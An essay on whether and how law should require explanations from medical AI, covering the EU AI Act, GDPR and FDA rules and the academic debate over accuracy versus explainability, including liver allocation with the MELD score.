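The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions that hospitals will receive must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe any ability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a developer has to describe a SHAP chart only if the system has one.

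A regulator could read the general duty more strictly and argue that nobody can interpret a sepsis score of 70 without knowing what produced it. A developer could reply that a doctor can interpret the score if she knows that one in five patients with such a score has sepsis. The technical standards may settle this when they appear.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording allows for such tools but does not oblige anyone to build them. Adding an explanation would not necessarily reduce automation bias, since explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in some experiments.

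Only the European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to the person affected. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only systems on the list, so it doesn't cover a typical cancer detector. Where it applies, a hospital could arguably satisfy it by telling a patient that the triage system had recommended a lower priority, that a nurse had agreed, and that the main reasons were her stable blood pressure and mild pain. The hospital would not have to say how the system weighed them.

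It is also unclear when this right starts. The 2026 law postponed the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets out their makers' duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on a classification that doesn't take effect until December 2027, so a patient probably could not rely on it before then.

Article 86 doesn't give patients a right to an explanation of a lung nodule detector's output, because the detector is a medical device and isn't on the list. Ankolekar (2026) reads the Act more broadly in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, arguing that it creates a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI recommendations, such as one that gives a lung nodule an 87% chance of being cancer.

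Ankolekar is more persuasive on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose right to information covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Most medical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician usually makes the final decision, so human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they get | Does it cover a typical diagnostic device? |
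|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and any explanation features | Yes, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | The means to interpret, override and stop it | Yes, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, unless it is also on the list |
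| GDPR | The person affected | Meaningful information about the logic | Only if no human makes the decision |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the Commission's first proposal did not include the right in Article 86. The programme also questions the right's value if the GDPR already contains a similar one.

### The American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges AI devices mainly on evidence of safety and performance. Most reach the market after the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not generally require a device to explain each output.

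American law comes closer to requiring reasons when a company wants to avoid FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images, such as chest X-ray networks, can't qualify.

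This exemption favors software whose reasoning a doctor can check, such as a program that applies a published guideline. What it requires of a complex model is less clear. In guidance from 2022, since revised, the FDA recommended a plain-language description of the software's logic, its data and the studies that validated it, which is again mostly information about the system. Under the same guidance, software that issues sepsis alerts counted as a device, so a developer could not avoid review by adding a list of reasons to a sepsis model's output.

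### What sold products show

There is little evidence on how many commercial products show explanations to clinicians. In Wadie and colleagues' review of point-of-care imaging, at least 10 of the 12 studies of commercial products did not report showing users anything like an explanation. Some of the products may have had explanation features that the papers did not mention.

Article 13 could improve this evidence because it will require makers to list their explanation features in the instructions, where an auditor could count them. The count would measure how common explanations are, but not whether they are faithful. A company could meet a bare requirement to "provide an explanation" by adding a heat map that gives the radiologist no useful information.

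### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explainability in medical AI. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) set out his argument in *"Just" accuracy?* before disputing it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium because experience and trials had shown that the drugs worked, even though doctors did not know how, and that medical knowledge has many such gaps. He concludes that hospitals should demand careful proof of a model's accuracy, and that also demanding explanations could push developers towards less accurate models.

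In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues criticised the "false hope" that current methods can explain individual predictions. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. For a single patient, though, a doctor usually can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to fall back on intuition.

Boris Babic and colleagues made a related case in *Science* that year, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. They argue that a post-hoc explanation leaves the black box as opaque as before but gives users the impression that they understand it, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can change the explanation, and that explanations do little for accountability. A product may contain several black boxes, so after an accident an investigator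 would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports these arguments against relying on current post-hoc methods. The arguments are weaker against interpretable models, which Babic and colleagues themselves prefer for some decisions.

### The reply from Cinà and colleagues

Cinà and colleagues argue that the remedy for misread explanations is training. Every technology fails sometimes, they say, and nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests because many researchers misuse p-values. Their paper circulated from 2022 and appeared in a journal in December 2025.

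They also think Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies more to images than to health records. A highlighted pixel has no meaning of its own, but a doctor knows what a high glucose reading is. If the model gives a strange reason, she can report it, and several such reports may expose a fault that affects many patients. This would work for the older Epic sepsis model if its explanations named antibiotic orders, but not if they named fever and lactate, because doctors wouldn't report reasons that look right.

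They write that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanation methods show the models to be clinically implausible, but they give no figures to support this. If they are right, explanations already do a lot of good that no study of clinicians would detect.

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà and colleagues don't ask for a strict legal requirement, and they acknowledge that explanation methods may not be mature enough for one. They suggest that guidelines could let developers choose a method and require them to justify the choice. Their position is closer to their opponents' than the title implies, since they mainly oppose abandoning explanations, while Babic and colleagues oppose making them compulsory.

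### Is an AI model like a drug?

London's comparison works best for a randomised trial. If researchers assign patients to a treatment by chance, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference in their health must come from the treatment or from luck. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the treatment works. The Swedish mammography trial tested AI in this way, so its result holds whether or not anyone can explain the system's scores.

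Most medical AI has not been through such a trial, and often it has not been tested on a second dataset. A developer who uses the drug analogy to avoid explaining a model should also have to supply the kind of evidence required for drugs.

The analogy with aspirin is weaker when a model moves to another hospital. Aspirin acts on much the same biology in any hospital, although trial patients are often unrepresentative, as Cinà and colleagues point out. A model can also depend on staff habits. If a sepsis model relies on antibiotic orders, its alerts will come later in a hospital where doctors order antibiotics later, even if the patients are identical.

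Software companies also routinely retrain their models after approval, whereas a company that altered the aspirin molecule would have a new drug. The two versions of the Epic model used different methods and had different accuracy, so a trial of the first would have been weak evidence about the second. US law allows the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance, and Article 13 requires instructions to list any changes the developer had planned at the initial assessment, but neither rule makes the old evidence apply fully to the new version.

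A hospital can deal with much of this by checking its own results. Suppose one sepsis alert in four was correct in the original study, but only one in eight is correct at the new hospital. Among 100 alerts, staff would expect about 25 to be correct and find about 12. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, so the hospital would probably notice the problem within 100 alerts, which might take a few weeks. But if a system flags a rare cancer twice a month, 100 alerts would take more than four years.

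Explanations would be most valuable in cases like the rare cancer, if they could warn of a fault before there were enough results to reveal it. So far there is only weak evidence that they can. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays at new hospitals, the model's confidence was a better guide to its errors than its heat maps were.

Cinà and colleagues also compare medical AI to X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. This is a good reason to teach doctors about a model's inputs, weak points and error rates. But a radiographer doesn't need a separate account of how the machine produced each image, so the comparison supports giving doctors information about the system more than explanations of single outputs. Similarly, doctors may not know exactly how lithium works, but they know that too much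 is toxic and they check patients' blood levels.

### Who gets the liver

The case for explanations is different when a hospital has to refuse someone treatment. Rueda and colleagues discuss donated livers, which many countries allocate with a score called MELD. In its original form, it uses three blood measurements:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a more urgent need. A patient with a bilirubin of 4 mg/dL, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 3 mg/dL scores 30. If a clerk enters her creatinine as 1.5, her score falls to 23 and she drops down the list. She or her doctor can find the error with a calculator.

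The United Kingdom uses a system with 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to estimate which patient would benefit most from a donated liver. It is harder to follow than a simpler score, but its designers can still state how much weight each variable has. Neural networks may predict transplant survival more accurately, but they provide no such weights. Rueda and colleagues worry that a network could infer a patient's occupation or place of residence from a combination of clinical variables, and that nobody would know how much this had affected the patient's place on the waiting list.

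They argue that a patient who may die because someone else received the liver is entitled to know the reasons for that decision, and that a fair procedure matters as well as a good result. They are more accepting of black boxes when no patient has to be turned down, for instance when there are three livers and three suitable patients.

Babic and colleagues accept this exception. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines, they would choose an interpretable model to rank patients, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A SHAP chart would be a poor substitute, because a patient who wants to contest her ranking needs to know the rule that applied to everyone. An auditor could test a black box for bias by comparing how it treats similar patients, but that wouldn't help the patient find a mistake in her own case.

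The public may value accuracy over explainability in medicine. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted both accuracy and interpretability but chose accuracy when the stakes were high, including in the allocation of scarce treatments. Most members of citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, although they preferred explanations in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that a vote can't settle an ethical question. That is true, but the results make it harder to defend explainability on the grounds that patients want it.

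### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would rather avoid black boxes than require explanations of them. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem.

The milder rule is more practical than a duty to explain because a regulator can compare two AUROCs but can't easily tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. It would probably affect models that use tabular clinical data most, since interpretable image models are often somewhat less accurate. Companies might deliberately build a weak interpretable model to make their own product look necessary, so an independent team would have to build or check the comparison.

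### Facts and values

Several of these disputes are about facts, and researchers could find out whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors, whether they reveal faults that local testing misses, and how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on a given task. London's position would be much weaker if explanations regularly exposed dangerous models that had passed validation, and Cinà and colleagues' position would be weaker if explanations almost never did.

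Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose 850 of 1,000 transplant patients survive for a year if a hospital uses a published formula, and 870 if it uses a neural network that nobody can understand. Someone who cares most about results will choose the network and save 20 more people. Someone who thinks patients have a right to check a rule their lives depend on may choose the formula. More data could change the estimate of 20, but people would still have to decide how many deaths to accept to preserve that right.

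This conflict is much milder in most diagnosis. A woman having a mammogram isn't competing with other patients for the result, and an accurate reading serves her better than a well-explained but less accurate one. The fairness argument is therefore a strong reason to use interpretable models in allocation and triage, but a weak reason to require heat maps in radiology.

### Weak demand or weak methods

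The lack of legal demand does not explain well why the methods themselves are weak. Machine learning researchers invented hundreds of explanation methods without any regulator asking for them, and most of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed proposed a new one. Academic teams, who seldom need approval for a product, also neglected to test their explanations on users. No rule could have given researchers a correct answer to score explanations against.

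Weak demand better accounts for why companies don't test their products' explanations. As long as regulators approve products on performance alone, a company loses nothing by leaving those explanations untested.

Lending offers a rough comparison. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, but this has not made post-hoc explanations reliable. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists at technology and finance companies, most had seen explanation methods contradict each other. A legal duty to give reasons may encourage simple models more than it improves explanations of complex ones.

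The new EU duties could provide better evidence of whether weak demand has held explanation methods back. If companies sell the same devices in Europe and America, researchers could compare the explanations in the two versions after August 2028. Weak demand would have been holding the methods back if the European explanations scored better in tests with planted faults or helped clinicians reject more wrong advice. If the European versions only had more heat maps, that would show only that companies respond to rules.

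A regulator could learn more by paying for a trial. It could choose one task, such as reading chest X-rays, and offer several companies enough money to develop the best explanations they can. Clinicians would then see each model's predictions, some of them wrong, with the real explanation, a placebo explanation, or none. If no company's explanations did better than the placebo, regulators would have been right not to require explanations. If some did, a regulator could reasonably require other companies to match them on that task.
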